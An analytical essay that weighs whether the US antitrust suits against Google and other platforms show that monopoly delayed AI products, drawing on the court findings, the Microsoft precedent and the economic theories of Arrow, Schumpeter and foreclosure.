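# Do antitrust cases against large platforms show that monopoly suppressed innovation in AI products?

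## The claim, the cases and what would count as proof

Antitrust law protects competition between firms. The oldest federal antitrust statute in the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolize a market. Since 2020 federal enforcers have brought five monopolization suits against large technology companies, two against Google and one each against Meta, Amazon and Apple. These suits force companies to hand over emails, contracts and data that outsiders would not otherwise see, and they require executives to testify under oath. Critics of the large platforms say the material now public proves that monopoly power slows innovation, and that it has delayed AI products such as chatbots and assistants.

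The second is harder to prove than the first. In the most advanced of the five cases, over Google's search engine, a federal court found that Google kept its monopoly illegally and that its contracts gave other firms less reason to invest in search. Because that finding is about search, anyone who wants to show that the same conduct held back AI products needs evidence about AI products, or at least a link between the two.

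### Search engines and AI products

A general search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, answers any kind of query from an index, a database of pages copied from across the web. It finds the pages that match a query, ranks them and returns links, usually with advertisements if the query suggests that the user wants to buy something. How well it ranks pages depends on scale, meaning the volume of queries and clicks it can learn from. The U.S. Department of Justice states in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that Google trained one of its ranking signals on thirteen months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would need more than seventeen years to collect.

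People usually search from the box in their browser bar or on their phone's home screen, and relatively few type a search engine's address. That box uses the default search engine. Default placement means being the search engine or assistant that a device or browser uses unless the user changes it, which users rarely do. In 2021 Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion under contracts that gave it default placement and kept rivals from having it. These contracts are the exclusive distribution agreements at the centre of the search case. About half of all US queries went through the defaults they covered.

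Generative AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini use trained models to produce text, images or code. In his remedies ruling in the search case, *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) describes the large language models inside these products as systems that predict the next token, a short word or small unit of language, from the tokens before it. Chatbots overlap with search engines because people ask both the same sort of factual questions, but chatbots also write code and compose letters, which traditional search engines do not.

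On its own, a language model answers from its training data, which goes out of date. The usual fix is grounding, in which the product fetches current information, often from a search index, and gives it to the model along with the question. A company with a chatbot may therefore want a current index of the web, as well as a place on people's phones. Google already has both in search. If conduct in the search market did hold back AI products, limiting rivals' access to the index and to phones are two of the ways it could have done so.

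### Four forms of the claim

The claim that monopoly suppressed AI innovation can mean at least four things, and a document that settles one may be useless for the others.

The monopolist may hold back its own product. Google sells advertisements next to its search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from those results. Proof would be a series of dated internal documents showing that Google had a working product and decided not to launch it because it would lose search revenue. The reason is hard to establish because companies also hold back products that invent facts, cost too much to run or might embarrass them. Google released the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, as Mehta recounts, but OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022. The five-year gap is consistent with a company protecting its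 ads, but also with one whose prototypes were not good enough yet. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what Google would have done with the same prototypes if it had faced a serious rival in search.

Rivals may not invest if Google has blocked their access to users. The evidence would be budgets, board papers or venture capitalists' files showing that somebody considered funding a product and decided against it for that reason. Low investment alone would not be enough, because search engines are expensive to build and Google's was very good, which would have deterred some investors even if access had been open. For the claim about AI, the withheld money must also have been meant for AI products. The search court heard that investors stayed away from search engines, but this counts toward AI only if those engines would have grown into AI products, or if the same investors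 turned down AI companies for the same reason.

A rival may also finish its product and then fail to get it to users. Contracts are the best evidence of this, ideally together with testimony from a phone maker that wanted to carry the product but turned it down because of a clause. But a contract can't show how many people would have used the product if they had come across it. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, illustrates the difficulty. It had its own index and a ranking model that used AI, and it could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years of launching. The court found that Neeva could not gain a foothold "in part because" it had to rely on less efficient distribution. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes that finding but writes later in the same brief that Neeva failed "primarily" because it could not reach users. The difference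 matters because if distribution was only part of the cause, Neeva might have failed even with better access to users.

The last form concerns the direction of research. A monopolist that fears no rival can set its engineers to work on ad pricing instead of better answers, and engineers elsewhere may leave the field. Hiring data, patents, publications and research budgets could reveal such a shift, but only if compared with another country, another industry or the years before the conduct began. This form is the hardest to prove, and it is uncertain even whether the effect would be to slow AI products or speed them up. If Google's contracts made search engines a poor investment, some of the people and money that left search may have gone into language models, in which case the conduct sped up the development of AI products.

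All four are claims about something that did not happen, so each needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the conduct. The court condemned a set of contracts that helped Google keep its position, not its size or how it won that position. Google already had 80% of US queries in 2009. The counterfactual should therefore remove the contracts but keep a very large Google, with its money, its engineers and a good search engine. Comparing the real world with one of several evenly matched search engines will overstate the contracts' effect.

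Google made a similar argument in court, telling Mehta that there was "zero evidence" that Apple would have entered the search market if its agreement with Google had been non-exclusive. Mehta replied that Google's critique of the liability findings went too far, since he had already held that the agreements contributed significantly to the monopoly. That may well be right as law, but whether Apple would have built a search engine is still a good question for a historian of innovation.

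### Who sued whom

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law, and they divide the companies between them. The Justice Department, together with groups of states, brought both Google cases and the Apple case. The FTC sued Meta and Amazon. People often mistakenly credit the Google cases to the FTC, which did investigate Google's search business but closed that inquiry in 2013 without a monopolization suit.

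| Defendant | Plaintiff | Accusation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | Justice Department and states | Paid for exclusive default placement to keep its monopolies in general search and search text ads | Google lost in August 2024; the judge restricted its contracts and ordered data sharing but refused a breakup; both sides have appealed |
| Google (ad tech) | Justice Department and states | Monopolized tools that website publishers use to sell ad space | Google lost in April 2025; the judge refused a breakup in 2026; Google has appealed |
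| Meta | FTC | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove rivals in personal social networking | The FTC lost in November 2025 and has appealed |
| Amazon | FTC and states | Punishes sellers who charge less elsewhere and pushes them to use its delivery service | Trial still ahead |
| Apple | Justice Department and states | Restricts apps and accessories so that users find it hard to leave the iPhone | Trial still ahead |

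None of the five suits alleges a monopoly in AI products. Whatever they contribute on that subject, they contribute from the side.

The search case combines two suits. The Justice Department and 11 states filed the first in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories, led by Colorado, filed the second about two months later. After the trial court entered judgment in December 2025, Google appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In its opening brief of May 2026, it asked for a complete reversal and argued that the judge had used the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The government's cross-appeal challenges only the judge's refusal to ban Google's payments to distributors.

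The D.C. Circuit has not yet heard either appeal in the search case. The U.S. Department of Justice filed its final brief on 21 October 2026, marked "oral argument not yet scheduled", and the earliest date the two sides requested is 9 December, according to the legal news service Law360 in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The Meta appeal is before the same court, where the FTC was still urging the judges in October to reinstate its suit, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). There has been no report of an argument since. Google is also appealing its loss over ad tech, as Law360 notes in *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Amazon and Apple have yet to face trial, going by Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

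No enforcer has won a breakup. Goswami (2026), in *Google avoids another breakup*, counts three refusals within a year and quotes the journalist David Dayen, who asked why judges bother to find companies guilty of running a monopoly if they will not break them up. Meta fits that count only loosely, because the FTC lost the case and the judge never had to choose a remedy. In Google's search case, Dayen's question has a fairly precise answer, which directly affects what the case can prove about innovation.

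### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act bars a firm from holding back rivals by means other than competing on the merits. A firm may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product or by luck. A plaintiff must first prove that the defendant has monopoly power in a defined market, and then that its conduct harmed competition there. The defendant can answer with a justification. In the search case, the markets were general search services and the text ads on search pages, the conduct was the exclusive agreements, and the court accepted none of Google's justifications.

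In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit set two standards for how closely a plaintiff must tie the conduct to the monopoly. The case concerned Microsoft's campaign to protect Windows from Netscape's browser and the Java programming language. Neither product could replace Windows at the time. Together they might have become a platform for software that ran without Windows, but the court did not make the plaintiffs prove that they would have. It reasoned that no one can confidently reconstruct how a product would have developed without the exclusion, and that the firm responsible for the uncertainty should bear the consequences. For liability, it is enough that the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to the monopoly. Before breaking up a company, a judge needs a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct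 and the monopoly.

Mehta treated the standards as parts of a scale on which a heavier remedy needs stronger proof. His findings were strong enough to justify ordering Google to share some of its data with rivals. They were not strong enough to justify a forced sale of Chrome, Google's browser, because lawful factors, including the quality of its search engine and its consistent innovation, had also kept Google dominant. (He had other objections to the sale, including that it would be "incredibly messy".) Even the stricter test did not require but-for causation, meaning proof that Google would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. Google wanted the test read that way and the judge refused, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google also wanted him to calculate how much of its data and revenue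 came from the unlawful conduct, but he found no case that required this.

Under both tests, a plaintiff has to show causation only for the monopoly, and can therefore win without showing that any particular product was delayed. Suppressed innovation is one sign that competition suffered, and weaker incentives to innovate can serve as evidence of it, so the plaintiff doesn't have to name a missing product or say when it would have appeared. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly argues that plaintiffs did not have to show that phone makers and browser developers would have chosen the rivals Google had hobbled, because "the hamstringing is enough by itself."

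This is a sensible rule for stopping monopolists. Under a stricter one, a firm could escape liability by eliminating challengers early, before anyone could tell what they would have become. But a judge can apply the rule without deciding whether a chatbot would have reached the public in 2020 instead of 2022, so the verdict doesn't settle that question.

The timing of the search case further weakens its connection with AI. The pre-trial record closed in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and according to Mehta no witness at the liability trial testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, generative AI was central to the first witness's testimony. Mehta then extended parts of the judgment to AI products to keep Google from carrying its dominance in search over into AI, but he did not find that Google had already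 delayed a chatbot.

The lenient test is being challenged on appeal. Google argues that it does not govern whether conduct is exclusionary. A group of former antitrust enforcers goes further in an amicus brief, arguing that plaintiffs must first prove that the conduct was the but-for cause of some harm to competition before the lenient test applies. The U.S. Department of Justice answers that the *Microsoft* court condemned many acts without any but-for showing. If the D.C. Circuit sides with the former enforcers, monopolization cases will become harder to win. Plaintiffs would also have to provide counterfactual evidence that the search case did not require, so the next case might produce much better evidence of how monopoly affects new products.

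## What economic theory predicts

Economists approach the counterfactual through incentives, asking who would have gained from launching a new product and how much. Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive industry does. Joseph Schumpeter thought that monopoly profits pay for research. Foreclosure theory holds that research stops being worthwhile for rivals if a dominant firm keeps them from reaching customers. All three arguments can be true of the same market.

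### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The invention lowers the cost of making an existing product. In the competitive industry, price equals cost and no one earns a profit before the invention, so all the inventor's royalties are a gain. The monopolist already earns a profit, so it gains only the increase in that profit.

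In Arrow's model, a monopolist gains less from a cost-cutting invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Later economists called this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit merely replaces the old. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. An invention that cuts the unit cost to 50 raises its profit to 625, a gain of 225. A competitive industry sells 40 units at 60, so the inventor can charge a royalty of 10 per unit and collect 400. If the invention instead cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the inventor 2,025, a gap of 400, which equals the monopolist's original profit. Arrow proved that the gap never exceeds that profit, and that the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally greatest for small improvements.

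The proof assumes that only the monopolist can invent and that nobody else can enter. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers with better ideas can overturn, closer to competition. He also conceded that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value, which would strengthen its incentive to invent.

A more serious limit is that Arrow's invention makes an existing product cheaper, whereas a chatbot is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one has more to gain than a newcomer competing against the old one, if and only if the new product is better. This is probably because a firm selling both can set the two prices together, while a newcomer faces any price cuts the old seller makes. Whether a monopolist or a newcomer has more to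 gain from a chatbot therefore depends on the numbers in the particular case.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot would earn 60 over its lifetime, cost 25 to launch, and reduce a search monopolist's profits by 40, whoever sells it. If the monopolist faces no entrant, it loses 5 by launching (60 − 40 − 25), so it doesn't launch. An entrant has no search profits to lose and gains 35 as the only seller (60 − 25). Once the entrant has launched, the monopolist loses the 40 whether or not it launches its own chatbot. If it can win half of the chatbot market, launching adds 5 (30 − 25), so it launches too. The entrant still gains 5, so it would have launched even if it had expected this response.

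The example assumes that both firms know the figures, face the same launch cost and make equally good chatbots. It also assumes that the second chatbot neither enlarges the market nor takes anything more from search, and that competition between the two does not eat into the 60. Fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Monopolist with no entrant | Monopolist after an entrant has launched |
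|---|---|---|
| None | Loses 5 and holds back | Gains 5 and follows |
| Launch costs 15 | Gains 5 and launches unprompted | Gains 15 and follows |
| Launch costs 35 | Loses 15 and holds back | Loses 5 and stays out |
| Monopolist can win only 40% of the chatbot market | Loses 5 and holds back | Loses 1 and stays out |
| Chatbot takes only 30 from search | Gains 5 and launches unprompted | Gains 5 and follows |

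With the other figures unchanged, the monopolist waits and then follows only if the launch cost is between 20 and 30. The last row is realistic because a search company could reduce the overlap itself by showing the chatbot's answers only on queries that carry no ads.

The result also changes if the monopolist anticipates entry. Suppose that launching first would win it 60% of the chatbot market instead of half. The entrant's share would then be worth 24, which is less than the launch cost, so the entrant would stay out. The monopolist loses 5 by launching early. If it waits and an entrant arrives, it loses 35 (the lost 40, less the 5 it gains by following). It should therefore launch first if it thinks the chance of entry is above one in seven. So a monopolist that waits to protect its old profits must also think entry fairly unlikely, and its forecasts about rivals matter as much as its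 forecasts about ad revenue.

### Monopoly profits as a source of research money

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that large firms with some protection from competition drive much of technical progress. Research is expensive and often fails, and a firm can't recover the cost if rivals immediately copy every success. A firm with market power can recover it, and has the profits to fund the research.

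Arrow accepted part of this. He wrote that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer, though he called this an imperfect solution. He also expected private firms to neglect basic research in particular, since its results are mostly useful to other researchers and a firm can rarely charge for them. Google's publication of the transformer design in 2017 looks like an exception that search profits made affordable. If so, the monopoly may have sped up chatbot development at every company, including Google's later challengers.

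But a monopolist need not spend its profits on research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) cites testimony that Google spent more on securing defaults than on all its other search expenses combined. It also says that Google spent a small share of its sales on research compared with software and computer companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because monopoly inflates sales and so lowers the ratio. Schumpeter's argument depends on the total amount spent on research, and on what the firm would have spent with less profit and more rivals.

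Schumpeter thought that new products and methods continually destroy the positions of established firms, and that fear of this keeps even monopolists inventive. A contract that shuts out newcomers weakens that fear. Arrow was describing a secure monopolist and Schumpeter a threatened one, so the two economists disagree less than people often suppose.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tried to combine the two views in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). Their model puts two firms in each industry. When the firms are evenly matched, tougher competition lowers both firms' profits, so each has more to gain from getting ahead. When one has fallen behind, tougher competition makes catching up less profitable, so the laggard tries less hard. As competition increases from a low level, innovation first rises, because most industries contain evenly matched firms, and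 later falls as industries with a laggard become more common.

This curve gives no firm prediction for search, and even less of one for chatbots. Google cannot simply be placed at the low end, where more competition means more innovation, because the search market had one leader and some distant followers. In that situation, the model predicts that more competition discourages innovation. Competition in the model also means how hard firms fight over the same buyers, which is different from ending a contract that keeps a rival away from buyers.

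### Foreclosure and the rival's return

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) traces foreclosure theory to work by Salop and Scheffman in the 1980s, which showed how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs without pricing below its own. Exclusive contracts do this when they leave rivals with worse ways to reach customers. Robert Bork and other Chicago School critics objected that distributors would not sign unless the monopolist compensated them for the loss of competition, which it usually could not afford to do. The standard reply is that when a rival needs many customers to cover its costs or improve its product, each distributor that signs makes the rival weaker for everyone else, whom the monopolist doesn't have to compensate.

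Michael Whinston, the government's economist in the search trial, had built such models himself. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), he describes two ways Google's agreements harmed competition. Rivals received fewer queries to learn from, which made their search engines worse. They also had less reason to invest, because the agreements limited how many users a better search engine could win.

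To show how tight the limit was, Whinston asked the judge to imagine a much improved version of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine known for its privacy protections. This "Super Duck" would be better than Google by as much as Google then was better than its rivals. Drawing largely on Google's and Microsoft's own forecasts, Whinston estimated that if the defaults covering half of US queries went to a weaker search engine, 33% of all US queries would stay with the new default and 17% would return to Google. He reasoned that if Google kept the defaults, Super Duck could likewise win only 17% of all US queries from those the contracts covered, or about a third of them. This assumes that people would leave Google for a better newcomer as readily as they would return to Google, which may overstate the newcomer's gains.

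Whinston also applied the argument to Google. He argued that its defaults kept users even when quality slipped, and that its weak rivals posed little threat. "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition," he told the court. His slides, published as *Direct Testimony of Prof. Michael D. Whinston* (2023), supported this with internal documents. In 2010 the head of search ranking told an engineer to drop everything because Bing was improving. When European regulators required a choice screen, a menu from which users pick their search engine, Google added features in Europe beyond its normal plans. In 2020 it halved its planned investment in a search project it had begun to compete with Yahoo, having since overtaken Yahoo in search revenue. Whinston chose these examples for a trial, and all of them concern search, but they show Google adjusting its effort to the strength of its rivals.

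For Apple, the agreements worked more like a replacement effect, because they gave it search profits to protect even though it had no general search engine of its own. Google paid Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine, and the U.S. Department of Justice argues that Apple had to weigh any benefit from its own search engine against the loss of that money.

Whinston did not estimate how much better search would have been without the contracts. Such an estimate was "just an impossibility", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's transcript, because it would depend on how much rivals invested, how well they succeeded and whether Apple entered. He instead compared the contracts with less restrictive arrangements, such as unconditional revenue sharing, and argued that these would have given rivals a more equal chance at distribution. This comparison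 supports a conclusion about the direction of the contracts' effect, but it can't show when a missing product would have appeared.

In the chatbot example, foreclosure stops the entrant only if it cuts earnings below the launch cost. Contracts that put half of all users out of reach would cut the entrant's earnings from 60 to 30. At a launch cost of 25, it would still go ahead. At a cost of 32, the contracts would turn a gain of 28 into a loss of 2, and the entrant would give up. Without a competing entrant, the monopolist would lose 12 by launching, so nobody would get the chatbot. Foreclosure does the most damage when combined with the replacement effect, because the monopolist then has little reason to launch the product the entrant has abandoned.

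The figure of half is for search, though, and a chatbot that people reach through its own website or app may lose far fewer users. The argument from scale also applies only partly to chatbots. A language model learns from its training text before it has any users, so a lack of clicks should hurt a new chatbot less than a new search engine.

A dominant firm can restrict rivals' access to inputs as well as to distribution. In Besanson's model, a company sells app developers access to its AI model while competing with them through its own app. A developer's effort is proportional to its market share, so if the company gives a developer slower service, that developer loses users and then invests less. The company also loses fees, so foreclosure makes sense only if its own app is profitable enough and developers can't easily switch to another supplier. The same could apply to a search index that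 rival chatbots need for grounding, if they had no good substitute.

### What the evidence should look like

If the replacement effect delayed Google's AI products, documents prepared for launch decisions should list lost search revenue as a cost. Google should also have held back tools that answer shoppers' questions and released tools that write code or letters earlier, since those take little revenue from search ads. Delays should be shorter where Google has a strong competitor. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Google invested more in search in Russia and South Korea, where it faced Yandex and Naver, and the same comparison would be worth making for AI.

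If Schumpeter's argument is right, research budgets should rise and fall with search profits, and there should be long projects that smaller companies considered but could not afford. If foreclosure suppressed innovation, rivals' budgets should assume that the contracts limit how many users they can reach, and rivals should invest more wherever distribution is open. There is evidence of this second kind for search. Whinston presented a slide with a Microsoft executive's testimony that spending more on mobile search was "uneconomical" without distribution.

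Some findings, such as low investment by rivals, would fit more than one explanation. Foreclosure could cause it, but Schumpeter would also expect it in a field where only large firms can afford the research. Comparing search with a product that costs as much to develop but isn't covered by an exclusive contract would help distinguish the two explanations.

If Google was slow to release AI products, either foreclosure or the replacement effect could explain it. The difference matters to the accusation because any monopolist has existing profits to protect, including one that won its position entirely on quality. A memo in which Google worried about its ad revenue would therefore not show that its contracts delayed AI products, unless the contracts had also kept out a competitor that would have forced Google to move faster.

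A slow launch followed by a fast response is even harder to interpret. Google launched its chatbot Bard about three months after ChatGPT appeared and one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the timing to competitive pressure. The monopolist in the example behaves this way, but so would a company that had held back an unreliable product out of caution, once a competitor had shown that the public would tolerate mistakes. The most informative cases would be products for which only one of these motives applies. The replacement effect would better explain Google holding back a chatbot that its own testers considered reliable but that threatened ad revenue, while caution would better explain it holding back an unreliable chatbot that didn't threaten ad revenue.

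## What the Google courts found about innovation

Judge Mehta ruled on liability in the search case on 5 August 2024, after a nine-week trial. About a dozen of the 286 pages in his ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), deal with investment and innovation. There he found that Google's exclusive agreements had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search.

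The finding builds on two others. The agreements covered about half of US queries, putting most of those queries out of rivals' reach, and they deprived rivals of the scale they needed to improve. Both effects gave rivals less reason to invest, as Whinston had argued. Mehta did not name a product that would have existed without the agreements. His evidence was mostly about companies and investors that could have invested in search but did not, along with signs that Google could let its own quality slip without consequence.

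### Investors and start-ups

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that search was venture capital's "biggest no fly zone". His testimony was consistent with what Mehta saw in the market, where Google's dominance had gone unchallenged for well over a decade. Google attributed this long dominance to the quality of its search engine.

Nadella's remark is weak evidence on its own. He was describing other people's decisions, and he ran the company with the most to gain from a ruling against Google. An investor's written record of why it turned down a search company would be far better evidence. Investors also had several reasons to avoid search. Mehta counted high capital costs and Google's brand among the barriers to entry, along with distribution and scale. Venture capitalists did back at least one search company, the subscription search engine Neeva.

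Nadella's remark also doesn't carry over to AI. He testified in October 2023, when investors were already pouring money into companies that built language models. Mehta called the flow of money into generative AI "astonishing" in his remedies ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He thought the AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Google's contracts were in force the whole time, and they did not stop investors from funding chatbots, whatever their effect on investment in search engines.

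Neeva is the only start-up in this part of the case that had both a search engine and a generative AI product. Its co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had earlier run Google's advertising business, testified about how hard it was to win users while Google was the default search engine. Mehta accepted that Neeva failed partly because of poor distribution. Another possible explanation is price, because Neeva asked people to pay for something that Google and Bing give away. When the founders closed the service in 2023, they wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine at all, and they complained about the trouble of changing default settings. But they also blamed the economic climate, and founders have an obvious motive to blame causes outside the company.

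In January 2023, a few weeks before Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots, Neeva launched a feature that used a language model to write answers and cite the pages they came from. So Google's contracts did not prevent Neeva from inventing or launching the product. At most, they kept it from reaching enough people to survive. The data company Snowflake then bought Neeva and used its technology for business customers, so the skills stayed in AI after the consumer product ended.

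Branch Metrics built a tool that searched inside the apps on a phone. Its founder, Alexander Austin, testified that phone makers and carriers worried about their contracts with Google, and that Branch had to cut the tool back so that it would not send people to the web. Their worry is not quite the same as a ban in the contracts. Still, this testimony, which concerned ordinary search, describes a specific feature that a company built and then removed, and very little else in the case is as concrete.

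### Microsoft's choices

Microsoft had plenty of money to invest, and by the time of the trial it had spent close to $100 billion on search over two decades. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said that spending more on mobile search would be "uneconomical" without distribution. Nadella said Microsoft had been willing to lose as much as $15 billion a year to become the default search engine on Apple's devices.

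Google answered that Microsoft had itself to blame. Its lawyer questioned Nadella about phones that had Bing as the default but whose owners had gone to Google anyway. Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in its Firefox browser in 2014, but many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla did too in 2017. Edge, Microsoft's own browser, suggests that defaults do matter, because Bing is the default there and receives about 80% of queries. Edge users may be unusually fond of Microsoft, or unusually indifferent to which search engine they use, so that figure may overstate what a default would do for Bing elsewhere. Even so, it is far above Bing's share of the whole US market, which is about 6%.

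Mehta also found that Microsoft had been slow to see the importance of search on phones and had never caught up. This doesn't contradict Parakhin, because Microsoft could have fallen behind through its own mistake and then found that Google's contracts made catching up a bad investment. But the contracts can be blamed only for discouraging that investment, and nobody at the trial could say how large that effect was.

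Google also earned far more from search advertising than Bing did, with over $146 billion in 2021 compared with Bing's less than $12 billion in 2022. Mehta found that the agreements had capped rivals' advertising revenue, which left them with less to spend on improvement. If profits fund research, as Schumpeter argued, then a monopolist's contracts that keep profits from rivals also reduce the rivals' research.

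### Why Apple did not build a search engine

Apple was the most plausible new competitor in general search. It had engineers, hundreds of millions of devices and its own browser, and it had already built some search technology for Siri and for the search box on its phones. Mehta concluded that Apple had the capacity to launch a general search engine but that Google's payments discouraged it from doing so. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. Apple had estimated in 2018 that running a search engine would cost it about $6 billion a year on top of its existing spending.

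Google argued that Apple simply preferred the better product. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated the deal, testified that there was no valid alternative to Google. In a declaration of December 2024, after Google had lost, Cue gave further reasons for Apple not to build its own search engine. He said it would take billions of dollars and many years, require an advertising business that Apple did not want, and be risky because AI was changing search so fast. Apple was trying at the time to protect its payments from Google, so Cue had reason to play down any wish to compete. But his point about AI suggests that by 2024 generative AI was itself discouraging entry into traditional search.

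A rough calculation shows how much the contract could have mattered. An economist testifying for Google disclosed that Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches in Safari, its browser, so a payment of $20 billion implies about $56 billion in revenue. If Apple had tried its own search engine on a third of those searches and earned as much per search as Google did, which is a generous assumption, it would have taken in about $18.5 billion.

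| | Google pays only if it has every Safari default | Google pays for whatever searches it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's revenue from its own search engine | $18.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Payments lost | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Running cost | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Result for Apple | Loses $7.5 billion | Gains $5.8 billion |

Apple would lose money on a partial entry under the all-or-nothing contract, but would make money under a contract that pays by the search, as long as it earned at least about 70% as much per search as Google. The figures come from different years and leave out the initial cost of building the product, so they can't show that Apple would have entered. They do show that exclusivity matters even for a partner that likes Google's product, because it takes away the option of starting small.

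They also show a deterrent that would remain without exclusivity, because Apple would still lose $6.7 billion in payments. Some of Apple's reluctance came from Google paying for traffic at all, which Mehta's judgment still allows.

Even a definite finding that Apple would have built a search engine would be weak evidence about chatbots. Apple might have trained language models to improve its search results, or it might have assigned the same engineers to crawling and ranking web pages and reached generative AI later than it did.

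### Google's own quality

In 2020 Google studied how much revenue it would lose if its search results got worse. Mehta concluded from the study that Google could reduce quality significantly without losing search revenue. He treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power, comparable to being able to raise prices without losing customers.

Google answered the charge of complacency by pointing to its record of improvement. Microsoft had made the same argument in 2001, citing its research spending as a sign that it faced competition. The *Microsoft* court replied that "even monopolists have reason to invest in R&D", because innovation can increase a dominant firm's market share and delay competitors. A record of improvement is therefore compatible with monopoly power, though it counts against the cruder claim that monopolists stop inventing.

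The study bears on the replacement effect, though Mehta did not need to pursue the point. If a large drop in quality costs Google almost nothing, a large gain probably earns it little from existing users. Better answers are worth paying for mainly when they keep users from leaving, and few were leaving. An expensive language model that improved search results would therefore have been hard to justify on revenue alone. This is an inference about Google's incentives, not a finding about a decision it made. Google kept improving search anyway, and an estimate of how much it could lower quality without losing much revenue does not show that it planned to do so.

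Mehta did find that the agreements allowed Google to degrade its text ads as well as overcharge for them. Advertisers could no longer opt out of loose keyword matching, in which Google shows an ad on queries that merely resemble the words the advertiser chose. They also received less information about which queries had triggered their ads. These changes show how weak competition harmed advertisers, and they are better evidence than the 2020 study because Google actually made them. But removing a control that customers liked is quite different from failing to develop a new product.

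### What counted in Google's favour

The same opinion contains much that supports Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stated that Google "has not achieved market dominance by happenstance", and credited it with hiring thousands of skilled engineers, innovating consistently and making shrewd business decisions. Judge Mehta called the result the best search engine in the industry. Apple and Mozilla had occasionally compared Google with its rivals and found Google better. Google, unlike Microsoft, had also recognised early that search would move to phones.

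The plaintiffs also lost several of their claims. Mehta held that Google has no monopoly over search advertising as a whole, a market that includes ads on sites such as Amazon. Before the trial, he rejected the states' theory that Google harmed competition in search through its treatment of specialised services, such as sites for finding hotels or restaurants. The verdict is therefore not a finding that Google suppressed innovation wherever it operates.

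Mehta saw no contradiction between Google's merits and its liability. A company can build the best product and also sign contracts that make it harder for anyone to build a better one. The two are tangled together, because scale improves quality. Some of Google's lead in quality came from data that the default agreements brought in, and a fair account would not credit all of it to good engineering. Nor is Google's 80% share in 2009 a clean starting point from before the contracts, since it had been sharing revenue with Apple since 2005. (Safari was a minor browser then, and the iPhone did not exist, so the early agreements can't explain much of that 80%.)

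### Why the findings did not support a breakup

At the remedies stage, the government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and to keep open the possibility of a forced sale of Android, its phone operating system. Ordering a sale required stronger proof of causation than finding Google liable did, but the evidence did not separate the effect of Google's merits from the effect of its contracts.

The conduct remedies did not require Mehta to separate the two, because each addresses a specific harm he had already found. The contracts had locked up the defaults, so he could forbid exclusivity, and they had given Google data, some of which would otherwise have gone to rivals, so he could make Google share it. Neither order takes away much, if any, of what Google earned lawfully. A sale of Chrome would have, because about 20% of US queries come through copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves,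 and these are separate from the half that the unlawful contracts covered.

Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had another main objection to a forced sale. He wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached in seeking forced divestiture of these key assets", since Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints. A judge could refuse the sale on that ground even while fully accepting the finding on innovation.

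The judge who heard all the evidence would not say that the contracts accounted for most of Google's dominance. This does not withdraw the finding that incentives to invest had fallen, but it limits what anyone can conclude from that finding. Claims about the innovation that would have followed if Google had been less dominant need the same caution.

### What the search opinion found about AI

The government's original complaint alleged that Google was using similar restrictions to secure the next generation of devices, such as smart speakers and cars, where people search by talking to an assistant. But Mehta entered judgment for Google on the claim about its voice assistant before the trial began, so the part of the case closest to today's AI products produced no findings.

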